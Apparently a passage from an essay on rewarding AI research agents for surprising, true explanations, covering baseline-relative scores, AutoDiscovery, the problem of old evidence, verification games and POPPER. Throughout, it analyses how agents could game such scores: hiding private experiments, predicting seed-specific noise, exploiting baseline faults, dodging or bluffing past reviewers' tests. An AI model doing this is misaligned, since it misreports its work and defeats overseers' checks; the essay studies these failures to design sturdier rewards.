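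When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote ten claims with no selection step, it earned 1.10 in total, and 79% of the claims were true. The researchers also had an automated optimiser rewrite the model's instructions, with a reward for true claims that the panel doubted. The resulting instructions told Sonnet to draft 30 claims and keep the ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. It then earned 2.87, and 83% of the claims were true. When it instead kept the ten claims most likely to be true, as a plain score encourages, it earned only 0.91, less than with no selection.

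The result is encouraging but fragile. It covers one model and one table, and a few claims that recurred across runs account for much of it. Without the ten most influential claims, the advantage over simply writing ten claims nearly disappears. Sonnet also may not have followed the instructions. When Yang and Shi separately asked it how likely the claims were, it rated 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had discarded.

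Their study also showed that the score can rise even when fewer claims are true. Another set of instructions, tuned to score well with a language-model judge for novel and high-quality ideas, cut the share of true claims by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 69% to 26% but raised its score by 1.04. The panel also doubted most of the false claims, so they lowered the score only slightly. Yang and Shi therefore counted a higher score as an improvement only if the share of true claims was at least 80% of the baseline share.

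The logarithmic score has the same tendency. An agent that gives a 20% chance to claims the baseline puts at 5% earns about 0.14 nats per claim on average, although four in five of the claims fail. This is respectable forecasting, but an explanation whose bold consequences mostly fail is a bad explanation, so anyone using such a score needs to look at the failures as well as the total.

### Earning the reward without an explanation

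The bigger problem is that the formula depends only on p and b, so it rewards the agent for knowing something the baseline forecaster doesn't, wherever that knowledge came from.

The simplest source is an experiment the agent has already run. Suppose it tries a hundred topics in private and finds that the model flatters users about gardening far more than about cooking. A forecaster would have given this result a 5% chance. The agent "predicts" it with near certainty and scores ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, about 3 nats. That is five times the expected gain from Hidden answer, at almost no risk. The agent needn't know why gardening is special, and it can attach the result to whatever explanation it is offering.

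The Brier version reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The measured result scores 0.95², or about 0.90, still about three and a half times the 0.25 from Hidden answer.

Yang and Shi show how much measurement alone can add to an agent's earnings. In part of their study, GPT-6 Astra could look up the results of 100 small experiments it had designed before making its claims, and the panel never saw those results. On both tables they used, GPT-6 Astra earned about 1.4 more per run than when the researchers shuffled the results so that they carried no information. On one table, each experiment revealed almost exactly the quantity that settled the claims, which Yang and Shi describe as close to sampling the answer. The study's design allowed these measurements, but a secret measurement would have earned the same.

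Arbitrary detail can earn an even higher score. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, so that anyone who repeats the run with the same seed gets the same result. Suppose the agent has already run its flattery test with seed 17, seen an agreement rate of 0.637, and then predicts that rate to three decimals. A good forecaster might know that the rate will fall between 0.6 and 0.7, and spread her probability evenly over the hundred possible values. The agent earns ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for predicting a number of no interest to anyone, and it can do the same with seed 18.

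Researchers who build curious agents call a related difficulty the noisy TV problem. Amayuelas and colleagues explain that early designs rewarded an agent for observations that surprised it. Such an agent can get stuck on pure noise, such as static on a TV screen, because noise is always surprising. The usual remedy is to reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's prediction errors shrink, since predictions of static don't improve. A baseline-relative score gives some of the same protection, because an agent that hasn't measured the noise can't beat the baseline on it and so earns nothing.

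That suggests an easy fix for arbitrary detail, which is rerunning the test with a new seed after the agent has committed to its predictions. The third decimal will come out differently, so the agent will have no advantage.

A fresh seed doesn't solve the problem with the gardening result, because the effect will appear again if it is real. A better fix is to change the baseline by giving the forecaster everything the agent has measured and withholding only the explanation. The forecaster would then give the gardening result a probability of about 0.99, and the gain would fall to about 0.01 nats, which is closer to the value of the explanation itself. But this works only if the agent's records are complete, because an agent that can leave an experiment out of them would still gain its 3 nats. Some people will want to reward the gardening result anyway, since finding a surprising fact is useful.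 They should reward it as a finding and not as support for an explanation.

The baseline forecaster can also have less knowledge than the agent. If a small model sets the baseline for a large one, the large model steadily gains points by recalling things the small one never learned. Yang and Shi recommend a panel that has at least as much knowledge as the model it scores. Such a panel is hard to assemble when the model is the best one available.

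An agent can gain just as much from mistakes in the baseline. In an early version of their score, Yang and Shi asked the panel only for the probability that an effect was higher under some condition, and treated the remainder as the probability that it was lower. But the remainder also included the possibility of no real difference, which the panel on average thought the most likely outcome. Every "lower" claim therefore looked expected, so none could count as a surprise, even though more than half of the true claims were "lower" claims.

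When Claude Opus 5.5 could run experiments before making its claims, it happened to propose more "higher" claims. On one table its score nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.12, almost entirely because of that shift. Preregistered tests confirmed gains of this sort three times before an outside audit found the fault. Nobody had trained Opus on this score, but doing so would have pushed it towards "higher" claims whether or not anyone had noticed the fault.

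### AutoDiscovery

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), the best-known system that rewards surprise, lets a group of language-model agents choose both the research question and the test. Given a dataset, the agents propose a hypothesis, write code to test it, and analyse the result. The reward depends on how much the result changes the probability that a language model assigns to the hypothesis.

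To measure this, the system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. Suppose the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 without the result. The system represents this belief as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Starting from a uniform prior, 6 "true" and 24 "false" answers give Beta(7, 25), which has a mean of 0.22. If the model answers "true" all 30 times with the result, adding these answers to the earlier ones gives Beta(37, 25), which has a mean of 0.60.

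The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one. It counts only if the mean crosses 0.5, as it has here, because the model has then switched from leaning one way to leaning the other. Had the model said "true" 24 times at the start, the mean would have moved from 0.78 to 0.89, and the hypothesis would have earned nothing. Wrong opinion would also earn nothing, because the mean would not cross 0.5.

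The reward is 1 for a hypothesis that produces such a shift and 0 for one that doesn't. A tree search uses this reward to decide what to explore next. Each hypothesis can lead to further ones, and the search favours branches that have often produced surprises, while giving some weight to branches it has rarely visited.

This differs from rewarding correct predictions, because a refuted hypothesis earns as much as a confirmed one. More of the surprises were cases where the model believed a hypothesis and the data went against it. The agent is therefore rewarded for choosing an informative test. This removes the incentive to make safe predictions, but it also gives the agent no reason to have a good explanation, since a plausible but false hypothesis earns the same reward.

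Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods using the same reward. On four of the datasets, the researchers also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technology to judge the hypotheses, and they found 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises surprising too. The figure was 11% when the researchers instead rewarded hypotheses that a language model called surprising, and 15% when they rewarded those it called interesting. Measuring a change in belief therefore seems much better than asking a model for its opinion. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that surprising a language model is only a proxy for telling people something new.

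However, the baseline was flawed because the system asked the model for its initial belief without including what the search had already found. After finding that flattery rises when users sound confident about politics, the system could "discover" the same thing about sport, medicine and cooking, and each result would count as surprising. With the logarithmic score, one finding that the baseline rates at 5% would earn about 3 nats, and ten near-copies would earn about 30.

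Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. Before asking the model for its initial belief, they showed it the 25 most similar hypotheses from earlier in the search, with their results. On five datasets, the average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell from 85 to 53, a net drop of about 37.5%. The earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but also created new ones, equal to 16% of the original number, by leading the model to expect the wrong thing.

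Human experts also found the problem, but less often. In small samples, they judged that earlier findings would have been informative about 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses (29.5%) and 8 of the 32 social science hypotheses (25%) that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising.

The natural response is to reward only findings that are still surprising under the updated baseline. Agarwal and colleagues tried this in the follow-up, and the search explored different hypotheses but ended up with almost the same number of these findings. The new reward probably didn't help much because it influenced which branch to extend, but the system then picked at random from a list of hypotheses it had already written for that branch.

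Three changes to how the system chose hypotheses did help. It discarded a hypothesis if earlier findings had already moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, chose from the rest the one least similar to anything it had tested, and removed near-duplicates during the run instead of at the end. Together, these changes produced 30.6% more lasting surprises in runs of 500 hypotheses, and removing duplicates contributed the most. With the changes in place, switching between the old and new baselines for the reward made little difference.

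Some of this improvement is built in, because the same model supplied the beliefs for the filter and for the final count. The filter may also throw out hypotheses worth a second look, such as ones where the earlier evidence was weak. The finding does show that an agent can be rewarded many times for one discovery if the baseline doesn't account for what the agent has already found. It doesn't show that a better baseline would be useless in training, because the agents in these experiments weren't trained. The reward only steered their search, so it couldn't change what they thought of proposing, as a reward used in training could.

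### Mercury's orbit

If the baseline includes everything already known, known results earn the agent nothing, yet scientists often treat such results as excellent evidence. The standard example is Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slightly with every orbit. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the shift was a little larger than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gave the right amount. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style*, notes that nearly all physicists, then and now, have regarded this as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests. The other two, the bending of starlight by the Sun and the effect of gravity on the colour of light, were new predictions.

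A forecaster in 1915 would have given Mercury's extra shift a probability of about 1, because it had already been observed. Einstein's gain under the score would have been ln(1/1) = 0.

Philosophers know this as the problem of old evidence. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if learning E makes H more probable. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

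If E is already certain, then P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1, so the new probability of H equals the old one. E therefore seems to provide no support for H.

Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, discusses two of the main solutions to this problem. One is to ask how probable the evidence would have been for someone who didn't know it. The other is to say that general relativity was supported by the discovery that it accounts for Mercury's orbit, which was new in 1915. Howson rejects this second idea because it makes a piece of mathematics the evidence for a theory about the physical world. He prefers to compare how probable Mercury's extra shift was under each theory. It was just what general relativity led people to expect, but extremely unlikely if Newton's theory was right. The ratio of those two probabilities measures the support, regardless of when anyone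 learned of the shift.

Howson's ratio is the baseline-relative score with a different baseline. Suppose relativity gives the observed shift a probability of 0.95 and Newton's theory gives it 0.01 (again, invented numbers). If the baseline b is the forecast of someone who has only Newton's theory, relativity scores ln 95, or about 4.6 nats, which measures how strongly the evidence favours it over Newton's theory. If b is instead the forecast of someone who has read the astronomy journals, the score is zero, because it now measures how much relativity adds to what people can already predict.

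The difference shows up among the safe predictions about flattery. Wrong opinion gets no credit on either baseline, because the approval-seeking explanation implies it too. Expertise, the prediction that a self-described professor sways the model no more than a beginner does, gets no credit against the published record. But an approval-seeking model might well be swayed more by the professor. If so, Expertise is evidence for opinion tracking, and a score that gives it no credit misses that evidence.

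Rewarding the agent for such published results would still be unwise, because it can shape its explanation to fit them. The philosopher Patrick Maher described two people who give the same sequence of 100 coin flips. One has watched the first 99 flips and predicts only the last. The other predicts the whole sequence in advance and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone trusts the second person more about flip 100, because she seems to have a method that works. An agent that fits its explanation to published results is like the person who watched the first 99 flips.

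Some philosophers therefore count a known result in a theory's favour only if the theorist didn't use it in building the theory. Mercury's orbit passes this test, because Einstein hadn't built it into general relativity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common objection that this makes a theory's standing depend on what the theorist was thinking. The objection is stronger for a language model, which often can't identify where an answer came from.

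Fitting a theory to known facts is not always a fault. In Howson's counterexample, someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, counts the black ones, and proposes that the whole urn has about the same proportion. The data suggested the hypothesis and also strongly support it. The economist John Maynard Keynes went further and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought theories that make predictions look better only because people usually had other good reasons for proposing them.

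Rewarding an agent for an explanation should be kept separate from deciding whether to believe it. Anyone deciding whether to believe an explanation should count everything it accounts for, including known results, and compare it with the best rival. For training, the baseline should include the published record, because otherwise the agent can earn reward by looking up known results. This gives a few good theories too little reward at first. General relativity would have earned nothing in 1915 for explaining the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but it would have earned a reward in 1919, when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse.

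Known results should still be able to lower the agent's score. Suppose an explanation implied that models defer to whoever seems to know more, and so gave Expertise only a 0.3 chance. It would rightly lose about 1.2 nats against a baseline of 0.99. But an agent that picks its own tests will leave Expertise out, so someone else has to include it.

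## Letting a reviewer choose after the agent has committed

A reviewer, human or machine, can test Expertise even if the agent would have left it out. Before the reviewer chooses any tests, the agent commits in writing to its explanation and a probability for each consequence, and can't change them afterwards. The reviewer then picks the tests, and only those count towards the agent's score.

### Why the agent has to answer first

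Suppose the agent's private trials have shown that Pushback and Advice fail. It can no longer leave them out, and it has to give a probability for Pushback without knowing whether anyone will test it. A high probability will badly hurt its score if the reviewer tests Pushback, but an honest, low one contradicts the explanation.

The agent could still announce the low probability and keep the bad explanation. An interpreter prevents this by deriving the probabilities from the explanation alone. The agent then has to repair the explanation, perhaps by adding that models also back down when a user expresses doubt. If the reviewer had named the tests first, the agent could have run them in private and written an explanation that fit only those results.

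The arithmetic is simple when the reviewer draws one of n consequences at random. If the agent announces probabilities r₁ to rₙ, its expected Brier penalty is the average

(1/n) × [E₁(r₁) + E₂(r₂) + … + Eₙ(rₙ)]

where Eᵢ(rᵢ) is the penalty it expects if the reviewer tests consequence i. Each term depends on only one of the announced probabilities, so the agent does best by being honest about every consequence. Suppose it is 99% sure of the four safe consequences of its explanation and 70% sure of the four risky ones. Choosing its own test, it would expect a penalty of about 0.01. Under the random draw it expects 0.11, and if the reviewer draws only from the risky four it expects 0.21.

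The agent can lower that penalty by learning more about the risky consequences. It can also lower it by giving an explanation that claims so little that all its consequences are safe, so the score still needs a baseline. The agent also has to commit to what its words mean. It has committed to very little if it can decide what counts as flattery, or how close "just as often" has to be, after the reviewer has chosen the tests.

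### One test for two skills

Reviewers can rarely test everything, so it matters how much one test reveals about the untested claims. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, study this problem using the example of a firm hiring a programmer. The firm cares about the sum of the candidate's maths skill x and coding skill y, each between 0 and 1. The candidate knows both numbers and wants to seem as good as possible. The firm can test only one skill, and the test measures it exactly.

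If the firm settles on the maths test in advance, it learns the candidate's maths skill, x, but nothing about his coding skill, y. It does better to let him choose, because he will take the test he is better at. If he chooses maths and scores x, the firm also knows that his coding skill lies between 0 and x. If all skill levels are equally likely, its best estimate of the two skills combined is 1.5x.

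The firm can do better still by letting the candidate set the odds, because it can then infer both skills from one test. He names a probability p, and the firm gives him the maths test with probability p and the coding test otherwise. The firm assumes that he has set p = x/(x + y), where x is his maths skill and y is his coding skill. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.3, so he names p = 2/3. If he gets the maths test and scores 0.6, the firm infers that his coding skill is half that, 0.3. If he gets the coding test and scores 0.3, it infers that his maths skill is twice that, 0.6.

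If he pretends to be equally good at both and names 1/2, the firm believes his total is 1.2 after a maths test and 0.6 after a coding test. The average is 0.9, his true total, and it would be the same for any other p he named. If he asks for a higher chance of getting the maths test, he is also telling the firm that his coding is weaker.

Lying here doesn't change the candidate's average payoff. Carroll and Egorov show that a risk-averse candidate prefers the truth, because a lie turns a guaranteed payoff into a gamble. They also describe a stricter version, in which the candidate states both skills outright and the firm tests each with a probability proportional to its claimed size. The firm treats anyone caught lying as worthless. If our candidate claims 0.9 in coding instead of 0.3, the firm tests his maths only 40% of the time. When it does, he is valued at 1.5, but when it tests his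 coding, he is caught and gets nothing. His expected payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

In both versions, the chance that the firm checks a claim matches that claim's share of the payoff. The firm doesn't need to know how common good programmers are, so either version would suit a reviewer who doesn't know how often research agents are right.

### When one random test is too few

Whether one test can reveal everything depends on how the rewards for different claims combine. A payoff is submodular if being right about one claim doesn't increase the value of being right about another, so the claims are substitutes or their rewards add up. A payoff is strictly supermodular if being right about one claim increases the value of being right about another, so the claims are complements.

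Take Hidden answer and Pushback, and suppose for now that the agent knows whether each is true. A reviewer who hears both claims tests one at random, and the agent gets nothing if the test refutes it. With substitutes, the agent earns 6 if the reviewer believes it is right about one claim and 10 for both. With complements, it earns 2 for one and 10 for both. (These numbers are invented.)

| The agent's position and claim | Expected reward, substitutes | Expected reward, complements |
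|---|---|---|
| Right about both, claims both | 10 | 10 |
| Right about one, claims that one | 6 | 2 |
| Right about one, claims both | 5 | 5 |

With substitutes, an agent that is right about only one claim prefers to admit it, so the reviewer can believe whatever the agent says about both. With complements, the same agent prefers to bluff. To stop it, the reviewer would need at least an 80% chance of testing the false claim. She doesn't know which claim is false, so she would need that chance for each, but with one test the two chances can't add up to more than 100%.

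For two claims, Carroll and Egorov prove that one test can reveal everything exactly when the payoff for both is no greater than the sum of the payoffs for each alone. With more claims, a submodular payoff is enough, and a strictly supermodular one rules it out. If only the better of two skills matters, the firm can test the one the candidate rates higher, but if only the worse one matters, no way of choosing a single test can reveal everything. Their result about letting the candidate set the odds also extends beyond simple sums to submodular payoffs that vary smoothly enough with each skill.

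This is awkward for research, because scientists often treat an explanation as refuted if one of its consequences fails. A trainer who rewards only explanations with no failed predictions makes the claims complements. If the trainer rewards each prediction separately, the total reward is a sum, so one random test can be enough.

Someone who trains an agent can also add a penalty for failed tests, an option that Carroll and Egorov deliberately exclude. Their receiver has no control over the payoffs, like an interviewer who must report truthfully to her boss. With a penalty of 8, the bluffing agent in the table has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, which is less than the 2 it gets for honesty, even when the claims are complements.

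### Accepting or rejecting the whole explanation

Reviewers often have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept a paper. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) analyse this case in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. A speaker wants a listener to accept a request, and whether the listener should accept depends on two facts, called aspects. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one.

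Their main obstacle appears when a request deserves acceptance only if both aspects are good. A speaker for whom only the first is good, or only the second, can say whatever the deserving speaker says. Whichever aspect the listener checks, she can't tell the deserving speaker from the one for whom only that aspect is good. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that her probabilities of error for these three speakers must add up to at least 1, so if all three are equally common and there are no others, she is wrong at least a third of the time. With two aspects, she never has to do worse than that, whatever the mix of speakers, because either rejecting everyone or checking an aspect at random keeps the error rate to a third or less.

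A listener sometimes does better by letting the speaker choose what to show her than by checking his claims at random. Suppose each aspect is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the listener should accept if the total is at least 1. If she ignores the speaker, her lowest possible error rate is 1/4. Checking one of his claims at random, and accepting if it holds up, does no better. The best rule is to accept if he can show her one aspect of at least 2/3, which cuts the error rate to 1/6. The speaker's choice is useful here because one strong aspect is good evidence about the total.

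Randomness helps in a different example. There are three aspects, each either good or bad, and the listener should accept if at least two are good. She asks the speaker to name two good aspects, then checks one of them at random. If all eight combinations are equally likely, her error rate is 3/16, compared with at least 1/4 for any predictable rule. An explanation that needs several consequences to hold is more like this example than the first.

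In *Checking Cheap Talk*, Ball and Gao (2025) study an intermediate case. A seller names the k best of a product's N attributes without ranking them, and the buyer checks one of the k at random and buys if it is good. The longer this shortlist is, the less likely the checked attribute is to be good. Suppose there are four attributes, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. The buyer then finds a good attribute 80% of the time if the seller names one, 70% if she names two and 60% if she names three, compared with 50% if she makes no recommendation.

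When the price is high, the buyer does better to check something the seller left off the shortlist, so the arrangement fails. Longer shortlists still work at higher prices. For a research agent, the price is like the standard of proof. A reviewer who needs only modest support for an explanation can pick from the agent's few favourite predictions, but one with a high standard should want a long list or test a prediction that isn't on it.

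Ball and Gao also show that a single check can do little against an agent that knows where it is wrong. The agent can present an explanation with seven true consequences out of eight as if all eight were true, and the reviewer catches this only by checking the false one. In any equilibrium of their model, the reviewer therefore accepts such an explanation, on average, at least seven-eighths as often as one with eight true consequences. For an explanation with six true consequences out of eight, like the one about flattery, the figure is at least three-quarters.

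### Who picks the card

In theory, the listener need not lose anything by letting the speaker choose what to reveal. Glazer and Rubinstein also analysed a model in which the speaker shows one aspect, and the listener's best achievable result is the same. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tested whether this holds with people in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham.

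They recruited 540 students and split them into senders and receivers, who played 30 rounds with changing partners. In each round the sender saw two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions, or at least 9 in others. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. She earned a point, worth 50p, for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, while the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. In one version the receiver saw neither card before deciding. In the others she saw one, which either she or the sender had picked.

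| Good hand | Receiver sees no card | Receiver picks | Sender picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 11 or more | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Total of 9 or more | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The table gives the receiver's average points per round. The receiver scored much higher after seeing a card, but who picked the card made no statistically significant difference. This counts against the case for letting a reviewer choose.

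The two methods worked differently, however. With a threshold of 11, senders who claimed a good hand chose to show their higher card 96% of the time. They almost never lied about that card, so receivers caught a false claim in under 4% of cases and mostly judged whether the card was high enough. When receivers picked, they checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, but they caught a false claim in 30% of cases.

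As a result, the bad hands that receivers accepted depended on who picked the card. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that receivers accepted 68% of bad hands containing a 7 or higher when the sender picked the card and 44% when they picked it themselves. For bad hands with no high card, they accepted 14% when the sender picked and 23% when they picked. Letting receivers choose therefore better protected them against senders with one high card and one poor one, but it also let through more hands that were mediocre throughout. A research agent with one spectacular prediction and several false ones looks more like the first kind of sender.

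The game also leaves out the manipulation that matters most in research. The cards came from a random deal, and everyone knew what a 9 was worth. A research agent writes its own predictions, so it can produce as many consequences like Echo as it wants, and a reviewer may not notice how little they are worth. The experiment is good evidence that a listener can learn a lot from a speaker's strongest evidence when she knows how to judge it, but we can learn much less from it about letting an agent choose among predictions it made up.

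### Honest mistakes and noisy tests

In all of these models, the sender knows the truth and a check reveals it exactly. But a research agent may believe a wrong explanation, and an experiment can give the wrong answer.

This makes the results for claims the reviewer tests weaker evidence about the claims she doesn't test. The firm could work out the programmer's coding skill from a maths test because he knew both skills. An agent that is 80% sure of both Hidden answer and Pushback doesn't know whether either is true. If the test of Hidden answer succeeds, the reviewer learns something about the agent's judgement but still doesn't know whether Pushback is true.

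The agent still has an incentive to be honest about every consequence, because the argument from the average penalty requires only that the agent have beliefs and that the chance of a test not depend on the probability it announces. Suppose the agent only collects penalties, and the reviewer tests only predictions above 90%. An agent that is 95% sure will then announce 89% to avoid the test. A reviewer who wants to test bold predictions more often can correct for this by dividing each penalty by the chance of the test, so that a prediction with a one-in-ten chance of being tested counts ten times as much if it is tested. The correction works on average, but it makes individual scores much more erratic.

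Noise does more harm in schemes that penalize failed tests. An example is the earlier case where the claims are complements, so that being right about one is worth 2 and being right about both is worth 10, but with a penalty added for failing the test.

| How often the test is wrong | Penalty | Right about one, claims one | Right about one, claims both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
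| 20% | 8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 12 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A penalty of 8 prevents bluffing if the test is perfect, but not if the test is wrong 20% of the time. Raising the penalty to 12 makes honesty better than bluffing, but the agent then does best by making no claim, which scores zero. Running the same test three times and taking the majority result cuts a 20% error rate to about 10% if the errors are independent, and a penalty of 9 then works. Reviewers may therefore gain more from repeating a test than from raising the penalty.

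Carroll and Egorov anticipate some of this. They point out that the version with the harsh punishment is fragile, because a candidate who is slightly wrong about himself looks like a liar. Suppose the programmer honestly thinks his coding skill is 0.33 when it is 0.30. In the harsh version, the firm judges him worthless after a coding test. If he sets the odds instead, the firm estimates his total at 0.93 or 0.85, depending on the test, when it is really 0.90. In an example they constructed, this gentler method still works almost perfectly when the test is a little noisy.

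Their example of a professor setting an exam comes closer to research. One randomly chosen question may be too noisy, and students may not know which topics they are good at. The natural solution, they write, is to ask several questions, but they leave open how many to ask and how to choose the topics.

### What reviewers get wrong

Reviewers often know less than the agent, and even in a simple card game people aren't very good at deciding what to check. In the earlier version, Burdea and colleagues calculated how various rules would have done against the senders' actual behaviour, with a threshold of 11. They considered a receiver who accepted whenever the sender claimed a good hand and the checked card matched the claim. That receiver would have averaged 0.83 by always checking the higher claim, 0.79 by checking at random and 0.75 by always checking the lower one. No receiver checked the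 higher claim every time.

Reviewers also have favourite questions, and an agent can learn them over thousands of rounds of training. Suppose a reviewer picks Wrong opinion 65% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven consequences. Each of those, including Pushback, then has a 5% chance of being tested, compared with 12.5% under an even draw. So training puts less than half as much pressure on the agent to get Pushback right than an even draw would.

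The third weakness is that a test may fall outside the explanation's scope. A reviewer might ask whether disabling the heads that carry the user's opinion also stops the model from praising the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise are separable, so an explanation of agreement could be right and still fail this test. The agent should be able to say its explanation makes no prediction here, and score zero against the baseline. But it has to set those limits when it commits, or it could later declare any test it might fail out of scope. Reviewers should also check coverage, the share of possible tests on which the explanation makes a definite prediction, because an agent can avoid being wrong by predicting very little.

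The reviewer can write a list of questions and draw from it at random, which uses her knowledge but keeps her from picking her favourites. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a similar rule for groups of AI agents. A validator that can run only a few checks picks that many types of claim at random from a fixed list. The checks are quick tests of whether a proposal follows the rules and is consistent, so they take much less work than experiments. According to the paper, even partial audits can discipline what agents say, provided that the validator systematically discounts proposals it can't verify.

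The reviewer's chance of finding a failure depends heavily on which consequences are on the list. If she draws one test from all eight consequences of the flattery explanation, she has a 25% chance of hitting one of the two that fail. Two draws raise this to 46%. If she first crosses out the four safe consequences, one draw gives her a 50% chance and two give her 83%. Removing the safe consequences therefore helps slightly more than running a second experiment, and it takes only a little thought.

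Several reviewers can catch what one would miss if they are independent. Suppose each has a 70% chance of overlooking Pushback. Three independent reviewers would all overlook it 34% of the time. Three copies of the same language model would probably overlook the same things, so they would be little better than one. Reviewers with different training, or a mixture of people and models, should do better, although they will disagree more about what the explanation implies.

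The draw can only include questions that a reviewer thought of, however many reviewers there are. Requests for advice are easy to miss, because the user states no opinion and the conversation doesn't look like a disagreement. A reviewer who is paid the same whether or not the explanation passes has little reason to keep looking for such cases, unlike a model rewarded for finding failures.

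## Letting an adversarial model choose

A second model, the adversary, can choose the tests instead of the reviewer and be rewarded for finding predictions that fail. The proposer still commits to its explanation first. The adversary then reads the explanation and picks the tests it rates as most likely to produce a failed prediction.

### What the adversary is paid for

Suppose the adversary scores 1 for each tested prediction that fails and 0 for each that comes true. If it gives a prediction probability p of coming true, its expected score from testing that prediction is 1 − p. For Echo, that is about 0.01. If the adversary predicts that models will back down when a user questions them, it might give Pushback a probability of 0.3, for an expected score of 0.7. Nobody has to list trivial or already-known predictions, because the adversary would gain almost nothing by testing them.

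Training strengthens this preference through the same process that makes a proposer drift towards safe predictions. It should also discourage the adversary from returning to favourite questions. Once the proposer has learned to handle Pushback, the adversary gets no reward for asking about it and has to ask about something else. A salaried reviewer could keep asking about it, because their pay doesn't depend on the answers.

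A model can also examine more consequences than a person can. Suppose one in 50 of an explanation's consequences is false, and someone examines them in random order. A reviewer with time for ten has an 18% chance of finding a false one, while a model that examines 200 has a 98% chance. For an explanation of flattery, examining a consequence can mean sending a few hundred prompts to a language model, which is cheap. In a biology laboratory, the adversary could only reason through the 200 and then run experiments on the few that seemed most likely to be false.

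Fa and Culjak base their case for adversarial testing on how little effort an analysis now takes. Scientists have long known that they should try to refute their own claims, but each attempt took time they could have spent writing the paper. An agent that produces analyses with almost no human effort can produce attempted refutations just as easily, so scientists have less excuse for leaving them out. Fa and Culjak would treat a result as incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to falsify it. They also want journals to ask for a runnable analysis with each submission, so that reviewers can have an agent try to refute the paper's main claim.

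In Fa and Culjak's vitamin D experiment, two agents reached opposite conclusions from one dataset, which shows what such a critic might find. The first agent reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second reported a change of +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. In the first agent's units, that interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, so it includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had picked an analysis too imprecise to detect an association that small, so its result did not show that the association was absent. A critic could have found this by converting the units, but Fa and Culjak argue for their standard without testing whether a critic would.

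### POPPER and e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, the best-known system for automated falsification, named after the philosopher. It takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune signalling protein), and tests it with statistical analyses of existing datasets.

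Three language-model agents design, check and run each test. The design agent proposes a test relevant to the hypothesis, knowing which columns each dataset has but not the values in them. The relevance checker scores how closely the test relates to the hypothesis and rejects it if the score is too low. The execution agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2.

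Running several tests and stopping at the first small p-value would produce many false positives. POPPER therefore turns each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, a gambler who starts with a dollar and keeps staking all her winnings on such bets can't expect to end up with more than a dollar, whatever she bets on next and whenever she stops. So POPPER can multiply the e-values and check the product after every test.

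The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

for some κ between 0 and 1. The published numbers fit κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 then leaves the total unchanged, a smaller one raises it, and a larger one lowers it, at worst by half.

POPPER treats the hypothesis as validated when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false validations. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the threshold is 10. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches 10 at most one time in ten, which keeps the rate of false validations within the limit.

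For ZAP70, the calculation runs as follows.

| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between ZAP70 and proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlated activity of ZAP70 and interleukin-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Variants that affect both ZAP70 activity and the pathway in immune cells | None (failed round) | 0.5 | 1.33 |
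| 4 | Links between rare ZAP70 variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The final total of 30.78 is well above 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues give no factor for the failed third round, but the total implies it was 0.5, as if the test had run and found nothing at all. If the round had not counted, the total would have been about 61. Treating a crash as a null result is cautious, because it can only make validation harder.

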